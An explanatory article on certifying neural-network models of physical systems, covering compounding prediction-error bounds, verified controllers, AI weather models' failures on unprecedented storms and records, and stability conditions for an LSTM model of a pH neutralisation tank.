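# Certifying that a learned model of a physical system agrees with the real system

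## Learned models, limited data and what a certificate can say

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system that engineers want to predict or control, such as a water tank, a power grid, a robot arm or the atmosphere. A learned dynamics model is a neural network trained on data from the plant. It takes the plant's current state (the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as levels and temperatures) and the input applied to it, and returns the next state, the rate of change or some measured output. Engineers then use the network in place of the plant to make forecasts, choose control actions and sometimes prove safety properties. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee with stated probabilities, that some property of the network holds over a whole class of inputs and not only on the examples tested.

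Engineers turn to neural networks mainly because they lack the equations or because the equations take too long to solve. Bonassi (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Reconciling Deep Learning and Control Theory* (Politecnico di Milano), notes that deriving a model from physical laws takes time and close knowledge of the plant, and that designers often do not know all the laws involved. They must also rederive a model built around one operating point when they move the plant to another. In climate science, the motive is speed. A general circulation model can need months of computing to simulate a hundred years, according to Janvier and Meunier (2026) in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, and a network trained to imitate it is meant to cut that time.

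The motive for learning a model affects certification because an engineer who has equations that are slow to solve can compare the network with them at any state, while an engineer who has only recordings can check it only at measured states.

### What a test score measures

*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to train a recurrent network, a network with an internal memory. Engineers run experiments on the plant, cut the recorded inputs and outputs into shorter sequences, and assign these at random to a training set, a validation set and a test set. They adjust the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error on the training set, stop when the validation error no longer improves, and report the error on the test set. The test error is the standard evidence of generalisation, meaning accuracy on inputs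 that were not in the training data.

Test results are evidence only about conditions like those in the experiments. If nobody ran the tank close to overflowing, the tests don't check the model's accuracy there. Weather networks whose training data lacked the most extreme storms have failed on such storms.

The score is also an average, so a model that is off by 0.01 at 9,999 test points and by 50 at the remaining one has a mean absolute error of about 0.015, which looks excellent. The bad point might be tolerable if it came up only once in ten thousand predictions, but it can come up far more often when the network is used by a planner, a program that predicts the outcomes of many candidate actions and picks the one with the best prediction. Each prediction is the true outcome plus an error, so the search favours actions whose errors make them look good. The more candidates the planner tries,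 the more likely it is to pick one for which the network predicts a much better outcome than the true one. A low average error over recorded actions gives little protection against this, because the planner does not draw its actions from the recordings.

### How a small error grows

Predicting far ahead increases the error, because engineers feed the network's output back in as its next input. Each step then starts from a slightly wrong state and adds its own error. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) write in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that even small errors can grow quickly enough to make the predictions hard to rely on for ranking proposed actions.

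A formula puts a ceiling on the growth. Let F(x) be the plant's true rate of change in state x, and G(x) the network's. The formula needs two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest distance between F(x) and G(x) over all states. The second is the Lipschitz constant L of the network, the smallest number for which

‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of states x and y. In words, two states a certain distance apart never have rates of change more than L times that distance apart.

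Start the plant and the model in the same state and call the gap between them d. The gap widens for two reasons: the network's rate of change is wrong by up to ε, and the model has already drifted to a different state, which contributes up to L·d more. So d grows at a rate of at most ε + L·d. Integrating from d = 0 gives

error at time T ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, obtain the bound from Grönwall's lemma, a standard result on inequalities of this kind. A few values show how it behaves:

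| ε | L | T | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 1.47 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 5 | 110 |

The bound is proportional to ε, but doubling the time or the Lipschitz constant multiplies it by 75 or more. To extend the prediction from T = 5 to T = 10 and keep the bound at 1.47, an engineer would need a network about 150 times more accurate.

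The true error may be far below the bound. For example, if a plant has a single state variable x whose true rate of change is also x, and the network returns x + 0.01, then L = 1 and the error at T = 5 is 1.47, which equals the bound. If the true rate of change is instead −x and the network returns −x + 0.01, L and the bound are unchanged, but the error never exceeds 0.01 because this plant pulls nearby states together. The Lipschitz constant measures how steeply the rate of change varies with the state, but not whether that variation drives nearby states apart or together. A valid bound that is much larger than the true value is called conservative, and exponential bounds like this one often are. *Geometric regularization of autoencoders via observed stochastic dynamics* (2026) has a related bound for systems with random noise, with a constant substantially above 1 even at T = 1.

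Experiments confirm that prediction error behaves differently in stable and unstable systems. Lambert and colleagues trained networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables, where one number, ρ, set how stable the system was. Disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. For clearly stable systems, the prediction error settled at a steady level after a short time. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1. Above 1, the errors diverged so fast that the researchers could not usefully compute or plot them.

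To use the formula in a certificate, an engineer needs a worst-case value for ε; the mean error from a test set is not enough. If ε and L have been established only within some region of states, both the plant and the model must stay inside that region, which *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) handles as a separate step in its proof. Any error in the starting state also grows. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (2025) includes a term for this in its version of the bound. In the notation above, a starting error of δ adds δ·e^(LT), which is 1.48 when δ = 0.01, L = 1 and T = 5. Computing L exactly is NP-hard in general, even for networks with two layers, so engineers use overestimates. Because L is in the exponent, an overestimate can make the bound much larger.

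It also follows that a smaller one-step error does not always mean a better model. Janvier and colleagues compared networks trained on short predicted sequences and on longer ones. The networks trained on longer sequences had a somewhat larger error in the rate of change, but they predicted long trajectories better and matched the plant's sensitivities more closely.

### Safe on the model, safe on the plant

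Proving that a controller is safe on the learned model is different from proving that the model agrees with the plant, though people often confuse the two. The safety proof can be complete and correct even when the model does not agree with the plant.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) prove the first kind of claim in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They train a controller by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes over many trials. They assume that the rule giving the next state from the present state and action is a ReLU neural network (one that computes weighted sums and replaces negative values with zero), and that the verifier has the whole network. They then check whether the controller keeps the system out of every unsafe state for the first K steps, from any starting state in a fixed region.

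To answer, they enclose the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can get to from that region, and check whether the enclosure touches anything unsafe. They compute the enclosure by bound propagation, which starts with limits on the network's input and works out limits on its output layer by layer. For example, if x lies between −1 and 2, a ReLU unit applied to x gives a value between 0 and 2. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a false claim, but it can fail to certify a true one because its limits can be too loose. Subtracting that ReLU unit's output from an identical copy always gives 0, but simple bound propagation treats the two as unrelated and returns limits of −2 and 2. Wu and colleagues use a much tighter tool, α,β-CROWN, but the looseness still accumulates over many steps. They therefore train the controller on a short horizon first and lengthen it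 gradually. They also fine-tune extra controllers for starting states where one controller is not enough.

Wu and colleagues verified 80 steps for a car following a lane, 50 for a car avoiding moving obstacles, 50 for a drone flying in a vertical plane and 15 for a drone in three dimensions. None of the earlier methods they compared could be verified from every starting state for more than 14 steps in any task. For one of those methods, CAP, sampling and proof gave very different results. On the vertical-plane drone with fixed obstacles, they sampled ten million starting states and found CAP's controller safe for 50 steps in 99.5% of them, but the verifier could not certify any part of the starting region for 50 steps. Conservative bounds may explain some of that gap, though the other 0.5% of samples were real failures.

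All of these proofs are about the network. In the lane-following task, the network approximates a "bicycle model", a set of equations that simplifies a car by treating it as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Wu and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that ReLU networks can represent many known systems exactly or approximately. That is a fair point, but where the match is approximate, a proof about the physical system also needs a bound on the error.

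The car in this task must stay within 0.7 of the lane centre. Suppose one step of the controlled model can increase the distance between two states by at most 5%. A one-step error of ε can then grow over 80 steps to ε(1.05^80 − 1)/0.05, or roughly 970ε. Even if the car in the model never left the centre line, the one-step error would have to stay below about 0.0007 everywhere for this bound to guarantee that the real car stays within 0.7 of it.

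Much of control design skips this step and follows the certainty equivalence principle, which means designing the controller as if the model matched the plant exactly. Bonassi and colleagues consider that assumption too strong in most cases. An older review, *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018), reports the same problem in methods that compute a safe region and let a controller learn inside it. Their safety guarantee is no longer dependable if the computation misjudges the real disturbances. Even when the model is perfectly accurate, the controller can still be dangerous.

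### Four kinds of claim about the model

A certificate about the model itself may establish any of the following:

- The network's outputs stay in a physically possible range. The predicted level of a water tank, for example, always lies between empty and full.
- The error is bounded everywhere. A worst-case error bound is a number that the gap between network and plant never exceeds, anywhere in the input class.
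- The network's output nearly satisfies the plant's governing equation. The amount by which it fails to do so, called the residual, stays below a stated limit.
- The model plus an uncertainty margin contains the plant's behaviour. Whatever the plant does, it stays within a stated distance or set around the prediction.

The range claim is the weakest, because a network that returned "half full" for every input would satisfy it. It is still useful, since it rules out absurd predictions and requires knowing only the plant's limits. Bonassi and co-workers posed it for recurrent networks in 2020 as "safety verification".

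An error bound is much stronger, and the engineer can use it directly as the margin. Margins can also come from measurements. Bonassi and colleagues suggest treating the plant's output as the model's output plus an unknown disturbance from a bounded set, estimating that set from data, and allowing only plans that remain acceptable for every disturbance in it. If the set is too large, there may be no acceptable plan, and a set estimated from data is only as reliable as that data.

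A small residual does not guarantee a small error. By the growth formula, a learned model's trajectory that satisfies the plant's equation with a residual of at most ε = 0.01 at every moment can still end up 1.47 away from the truth. To bound the error, we must also show how strongly the plant amplifies small disturbances.

### Input classes, proofs and probabilities

The engineer makes each of these claims for an input class, which is a set of inputs, input sequences or states. For the tank, the class might be every starting level combined with every inflow sequence over the next hour that stays between zero and the pump's maximum. A wider class makes the certificate more useful but the proof harder. Because of the planner problem, the class should contain everything the planner is allowed to try, including actions that nobody has recorded.

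Such a class usually holds infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot exhaust it. Bound propagation can cover all of them at once, as can a mathematical argument about the network's weights. The alternative is to sample and attach a probability. Bonassi and colleagues outline one such method, the scenario approach, for the range claim. The engineer draws S starting states and input sequences at random, runs the network on each, and finds the smallest scaled copy of a chosen shape that contains all the outputs. If

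S ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then, with confidence 1 − β, a fresh random draw will produce an output outside the shape with probability below p. For p = 0.01 and β = one in a million, 2,964 runs are enough. The confidence covers the chance that the original sample was unlucky, while p covers the inputs still to come.

Both numbers apply to the distribution from which the engineer drew the samples. A planner, or a plant that has moved to new operating conditions, draws from a different distribution, and the planner may select an input that turns up only once in a thousand random draws. A proof that covers every input in the class avoids this problem. Bonassi uses only a recurrent network's stability properties to derive a range for its outputs that holds across the class, but warns that such ranges are often too wide to be usable. He recommends the sampled version for safety checks.

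## Weather models and storms missing from the training data

The atmosphere is a physical system with known equations. Forecasting centres solve them on large computers every day, and in recent years some have also begun to run neural networks, which produce a forecast in minutes. Most of these networks contain none of the equations. Engineers train the networks on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They usually use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One prediction step usually covers 6 to 24 hours, so a ten-day forecast chains 10 to 40 steps.

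Forty years of training data contain few of the strongest storms. Researchers can remove those few, retrain the network and test how it forecasts storms of that strength.

### A network trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps, and measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015 they deleted every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data. Because training on less data could itself make the forecasts worse, they made a second dataset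 of the same size by deleting random samples that contained no such storm. They trained five networks on each reduced dataset and five on the full data, each from different random starting weights.

The test set contained 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. The networks trained on the full data or the randomly thinned data forecast these storms fairly well, though usually a little too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. When the forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened at first, but the strengthening slowed near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the storm was already past 988 hPa at the start, these networks predicted that it would weaken, back towards the range in their training data. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours.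 Nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained with strong cyclones predicted that Lee would reach Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first and stay above 980 hPa for five days.

A forecaster could not have spotted the problem from the output. The usual scores would not have revealed it either, because the networks had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms, and predicted the cyclones' tracks about equally well.

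Sun and colleagues also found that networks could partly learn to predict strong cyclones in one ocean basin from those in another. They trained networks on data that lacked strong cyclones from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, but not both. These networks predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in the basin whose strong cyclones were left out, often to well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data.

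The networks that failed had trained on many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these could not replace the missing tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapor. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. An engineer therefore can't tell whether the data cover an input by checking that each variable lies within its recorded range.

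The experiment is limited to a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, and to FourCastNet, an older network that Sun and colleagues chose because training it takes little compute. They expect newer networks to behave the same way but did not test them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues trained a generative model on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas after withholding the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey's. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But the task was easier, because users supplied the storm's first hours of rain and a setting that asked for an extreme storm. FourCastNet had to predict the extreme storm from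 the state of the atmosphere.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real cases outside the range of the training data, without retraining any models. They took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 for 1979–2017 for each grid cell and calendar month, then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records over land outside Antarctica. They found 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. They then compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

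The three networks mostly beat HRES over all cases, but HRES beat them all on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short forecasts. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.

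Two later papers dispute that reading. Each of the three networks gives a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that for a certain kind of day the best possible average forecast is 38 °C and the local record is 40 °C. If we keep only the days that broke the record, the forecast was at least 2 °C too low on all of them, and 5 °C too low on a day that reached 43 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even when no better average forecast was possible. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They repeated one comparison using only cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

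A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same day that together give the probability of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on 2022 weather. They defined records using 1979–2021 data and scored every case, so false alarms counted too. When judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles were better than IFS-ENS on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

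In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues counted how often a heat record was hotter than every member of a forecast ensemble. This happened for 39–45% of records with IFS-ENS and for 9–17% with WeatherNext 2, a Google network also known as FGN. A standard statistical correction brought IFS-ENS down to 9–16%, so most of this gap came from a bias that forecasters can remove. The corrected IFS-ENS still did worse than the AI ensembles on scores that also count false alarms.

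The failure that Zhang and colleagues measured is real for single forecasts of this type, but it doesn't show that a network can't forecast values beyond a local record. The cyclone experiment suggests that a network could do so by learning from other places, since a value that would be a record in one place may be common in the data from another.

### Dubai's rain

In April 2024 a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on a square 100 km across around Dubai. The most in the training data for that square was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's network AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but predicted only about 25 mm.

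The networks could have done this by extrapolating from the weaker storms recorded at Dubai, or by what Sun and colleagues call translocation, using equally strong storms of the same kind recorded elsewhere. To find out which, they capped the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, left Dubai's own data unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to just above 30 mm. The network still predicted the storm's circulation correctly, and its global scores in 72 test forecasts barely changed.

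This is good evidence that rainfall data from other regions affect the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the cap not only removed strong storms but also added false examples in which storms like this one never bring more than 30 mm. Deleting the storms and retraining from scratch would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive for GraphCast.

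A model can underpredict heavy storms even when its training data includes a few strong examples. For the five heaviest storms of this type in 2020–2023, each with 90 mm or more, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30–60 mm, although its training data included one with 126 mm. One likely cause is that such storms are rare in the data. Another is blurring, because networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail and lose more of the detail in longer forecasts. Rarity alone can't explain why FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose to 44 mm one day ahead.

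A storm's track can be rare as well as its intensity. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but does poorly on the few storms that turn sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Right place, weak winds

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic networks, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they converted the ensemble's positions into a probability density map and scored the density at the storm's actual position. Among the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable tracks, FGN beat IFS-ENS on about 90% and GenCast did so on 78%. The percentages were lower for the earlier storms, at 68% for GenCast and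 58% for FourCastNet 3.

In the 2025 storms, both FGN and GenCast predicted maximum winds that were too weak for much of the forecast, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Much of this error probably comes from the training data. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would do the same. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained an FGN-type network on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones with their measured winds. Adding these measurements fixed much of the weakness, which had looked like a limit of the method. The network's three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model with a much finer grid.

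### Do the wind and pressure fit together?

Stronger winds go with lower central pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether the predicted storms follow this rule even when their winds are too weak. For every ensemble member at each time, they took the highest wind and the lowest pressure near the storm, then ranked the values within each dataset. The ranks stay the same if a network makes every wind 20% too weak, so comparing them measures only how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data.

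This check tests physical agreement separately from accuracy. A network that returned last year's storms instead of this year's would pass it but be useless as a forecast. The check also doesn't show that the wind is right for a given pressure, as Chalumeau and colleagues point out.

In their 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues used a stricter test, which compares actual values. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone should nearly satisfy

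g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, Z the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, g the acceleration of gravity and f a number that depends on latitude and accounts for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side is the centrifugal and Coriolis forces that oppose it. An engineer can solve for V using the network's Z and compare the result with the network's wind. The difference is a residual, which the engineer can compute without knowing the true weather.

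FourCastNet's forecasts failed this test within about 200 km of the storm's centre. Networks trained with strong cyclones forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, and networks trained without them could not, but both sets failed the test about equally. The residual therefore could not be used to tell which forecasts to trust. Sun and colleagues infer that forcing a network to respect the balance may not help it forecast storms missing from its training data.

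The networks do better on larger scales. Away from the equator, the wind should be close to the speed at which the Coriolis force balances the pressure force, a state called geostrophic balance. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) scores the difference between the two speeds. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) reports that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather were about as close to this balance as ERA5 once the researchers had smoothed ERA5 to the same level of detail.

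A network can reproduce the atmosphere's physics more closely and still forecast less accurately. In the atmosphere, tiny differences between two states grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones, which is known as the "butterfly effect". Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such growth in the version of Pangu-Weather that steps 24 hours at a time. The version with one-hour steps came much closer to reproducing this growth, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

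### From tested storms to an input class

A certified temperature bound exists for one weather network (see "Networks that solve field equations"), but the studies above only measure errors on particular storms. A certificate would have to cover a whole class of inputs, and a useful class might be every atmospheric state with a tropical cyclone whose central pressure is above 900 hPa. One input to FourCastNet consists of about 20 million numbers, so a test on 20 storms covers very little of that class.

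They don't support a strong statistical guarantee either. Suppose the 20 storms were independent random draws from all future Category 5 storms. We could then say with 95% confidence that the next storm has less than a 14% chance of producing a larger error than any of the 20, because 0.86 to the power 20 is about 0.05. With 178 storms, the figure falls to 1.7%. But the climate is warming, so past storms are not random draws from future ones, and the guarantee would not limit how large an error could be once it exceeded the earlier maximum.

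An error bound also requires a true value, and no dataset gives the exact state of the atmosphere. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the starting states of ECMWF's forecasts as the truth, the number of wind records in 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking of the models. A bound measured against ERA5 limits only the network's difference from ERA5, so bounding its difference from the real atmosphere requires adding ERA5's own error.

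Simulators built on known equations can help fill gaps in the data by producing storms that have never happened, but running one long enough for a rare storm to appear takes a lot of computation. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. On its own, the network got the frequency of heat waves wrong, even those expected every few decades. The team then used the network's forecasts to decide which of 400 PlaSim simulations to copy and which to stop. This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, and full simulations of them that engineers could add to a training set. These frequencies are accurate for PlaSim, but Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well PlaSim's rarest events match real ones.

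## A pH tank modelled by a recurrent network

A chemical tank is a much easier plant to certify than the atmosphere. This one has one input, one output and a state of three numbers, and engineers know its equations, so they can simulate it as often as they like. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019) used it in *LSTM Neural Networks* to test a method of "safety verification", which they presented at a conference in 2020. They want to use what engineers know about the plant to certify that the network's output is "always coherent with the output of the real system", at least for one class of inputs.

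The usual way to do this, they write, is to check that the network's output reachable set lies inside a known safe region. This shows only that the outputs stay in that region, which is less than the definition requires.

### The tank and its data

The plant neutralises acid. An acid, an alkali and a small amount of buffer (a solution that resists changes in pH) flow into a tank in separate streams. A sensor measures the pH of the liquid that flows out. A valve controls the alkaline flow, which is the plant's input. The acid and buffer flows are disturbances that the controller can't change.

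Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give the equations of the same tank. One of them balances volumes:

A · dx/dt = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − r(x + z)ⁿ.

Here x is the liquid level, A is the area of the tank's base, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the flows of acid, buffer and alkali. The last term is the outflow, in which r, z and n are constants. The outflow rises with the level, so an overfull tank drains back towards its normal level. Two more equations describe how the incoming liquid replaces the chemicals already dissolved in the tank. In normal operation the tank holds about 2.9 litres, and 33 millilitres flow through it every second, so a volume equal to its contents passes through in about 90 seconds. After several such periods, almost none of the starting mixture remains. A final equation gives the pH from the dissolved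 chemicals. Its powers of ten make the plant strongly nonlinear.

Bonassi, Terzi and their co-workers used a MATLAB simulator of a three-state model of this kind as the "real system", not a physical tank. They changed the alkaline flow in random steps, recorded the pH every 10 seconds, and added noise to both signals to keep the network from fitting the data too closely. This gave 4,400 samples for training (about 12 hours) and 2,250 for validation (about 6 hours). They then rescaled the samples using the mean and the largest deviation from it, so an output of 0 is the average pH and 1 or −1 is roughly the largest deviation from that average.

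### Five cells and their gates

The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to keep information over many steps. It has five cells, and each holds two numbers: a cell state c, which is its memory, and a hidden state h, which the other cells receive. (The 2019 paper uses these two names the other way round.) At every step, the network computes four quantities for each cell from the input u and the hidden states:

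- The forget gate, f = σ(W_f u + U_f h + b_f), is the fraction of the old memory that the cell keeps.
- The candidate, g = tanh(W_c u + U_c h + b_c), is the new information on offer.
- The input gate, i = σ(W_i u + U_i h + b_i), is the fraction of the candidate that enters the memory.
- The output gate, o = σ(W_o u + U_o h + b_o), is the fraction of the memory that the other cells and the output receive.

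The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. With a raised plus sign for the next step, and multiplying entry by entry, the network then updates its state and output:

c⁺ = f·c + i·g

h⁺ = o·tanh(c⁺)

y = Ch + b_y.

If a cell's forget gate stays at 0.9 and its input gate is almost closed, the cell loses a tenth of its memory at each step and half of it in about seven steps. At 0.99, losing half takes 69 steps, or more than 11 minutes for the tank.

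Every hidden state is a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. The output y therefore never differs from b_y by more than the sum of the absolute values in C. This bound holds for every LSTM, whatever its other weights, but the resulting range may be much wider than the safe one. Within that range, an ordinary LSTM can also oscillate without settling or become chaotic, as De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) note in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*.

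### Input-to-state stability

To exclude some of this behaviour, Bonassi and his co-workers require the network to be input-to-state stable (ISS). A system with state x and input u is ISS if there are functions β and γ such that, for every starting state, every allowed input sequence and every step k,

‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(largest ‖u‖ so far).

The first term depends on the starting state and shrinks to zero as k grows. The second depends on the largest input and is zero if the input is always zero. So after enough time, the bound on the state depends only on the size of the inputs. For the LSTM, the inequality has a third term for the bias b_c, which acts like a constant input and can hold the state away from zero.

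Consider a system with one state variable that follows

x⁺ = 0.5x + |u|·tanh(2x).

Since tanh never exceeds 1, the state is never larger than 0.5ᵏ|x₀| plus twice the largest input, so the system is ISS. With the input held at 1, x settles at about 2 if it starts at 1 and at about −2 if it starts at −1, so its long-run value depends on the starting state even though the long-run bound does not.

This matters because the engineer has to guess the network's starting state. Its ten state variables have no physical meaning, so there is nothing to measure. Bonassi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that ISS makes the effect of the starting state on the output die out. In his later thesis, Bonassi instead credits this to stronger properties, among them incremental input-to-state stability (δISS), which compares two runs, a and b, of the same system:

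‖x_k(a) − x_k(b)‖ ≤ β(‖x₀(a) − x₀(b)‖, k) + γ(largest ‖u(a) − u(b)‖ so far).

If both runs have the same input, the last term is zero and the two states must converge. If a small disturbance makes the inputs differ slightly, δISS still limits how far apart the states can be.

Neither property suits every plant. Bonassi and colleagues warn in their survey of recurrent networks that forcing stability on a network is reasonable only if the plant is stable in a similar way. This excludes plants with locally unstable equilibria, such as a pendulum balanced upright. If a small deviation from balance grows by 10% per step, a deviation of 0.001 becomes more than 0.1 after 50 steps, while a δISS network with the same input has to bring the two trajectories together. More training data would not remove this error, because the constraint causes it. Bonassi and colleagues advise engineers to check that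 the plant's recorded trajectories look stable before training the network. The pH tank's equations give good reason to expect stability, since the outflow corrects the level and fresh liquid replaces the old.

### Two conditions on the weights

An engineer can check ISS from the trained weights alone. Let f_max be the largest value that any forget gate can reach. To find an upper limit for it, add up the absolute values of each cell's forget-gate weights and bias, take the largest of the five sums, and apply σ. This works because the inputs and hidden states all lie between −1 and 1. Define i_max and o_max in the same way for the other two gates, and let ‖U_c‖ measure the size of the matrix U_c. The network is ISS if

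(1 + o_max)·f_max < 1 and (1 + o_max)·i_max·‖U_c‖ < 1.

The proof follows one number, V, the sum of the absolute values of all the cell and hidden states. Since tanh never makes a number larger, one step of the network gives

|c⁺| ≤ f_max|c| + i_max(‖U_c‖|h| + ‖W_c‖|u| + |b_c|)

and |h⁺| ≤ o_max|c⁺|. Adding the two inequalities multiplies everything on the right of the first by 1 + o_max. The two conditions say exactly that the factors in front of |c| and |h| are then below 1. So there is some δ above 0 for which

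V⁺ ≤ (1 − δ)V + 2‖W_c‖|u| + 2|b_c|.

At every step, V loses at least a fraction δ of its value and gains an amount limited by the input and the bias. A function with this property is called an ISS-Lyapunov function, and any system that has one is ISS by a standard theorem.

The inequality also gives a loose bound on the reachable set. With δ = 0.05, ‖W_c‖ = 1, no bias and inputs up to 1, it shows only that V eventually falls to 40 or less. The output depends on the five hidden states, and the equations of any LSTM already limit the sum of their absolute values to 5, so the inequality gives a worse bound on the output. Bonassi's group turned to sampling instead.

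The conditions are also strict. The sums of absolute values can't be negative, so o_max is at least 0.5 and f_max must be below 2/3. Each cell therefore loses at least a third of its stored memory every 10 seconds, although the liquid in the tank takes much longer to renew. The network has to keep information about slower changes by feeding the hidden states back into the candidate through U_c.

### Easier conditions and networks that need none

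Terzi and his co-workers, from the same group, replaced the pair with a single condition:

f_max + o_max·i_max·‖U_c‖ < 1.

If we measure U_c the same way in both papers, any network that satisfies the old pair also satisfies the single condition. The pair makes f_max and i_max·‖U_c‖ each smaller than 1/(1 + o_max), so the left side of the single condition is smaller than (1 + o_max)/(1 + o_max), which is 1. The reverse is not true. For a seven-cell network trained on the pH tank, Terzi and colleagues report f_max = 0.82, i_max = 0.51, o_max = 0.61 and ‖U_c‖ = 0.4. The single condition gives 0.94, so the network is ISS, but the first of the old conditions gives 1.32, which is above its limit of 1.

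The same network passed a stricter test for δISS. In the long run, the worst-case gap between two runs with the same input shrinks by about 5% per step, so it halves in roughly 14 steps, or a little over two minutes.

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, measure the state by its largest entry and arrive at

f_max + i_max·‖U_c‖ < 1.

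This condition doesn't involve the output gate, and they argue that including fewer weights makes training steadier. For the same value of ‖U_c‖, the condition is harder to satisfy because it omits o_max, which is below 1 and would make the second term smaller.

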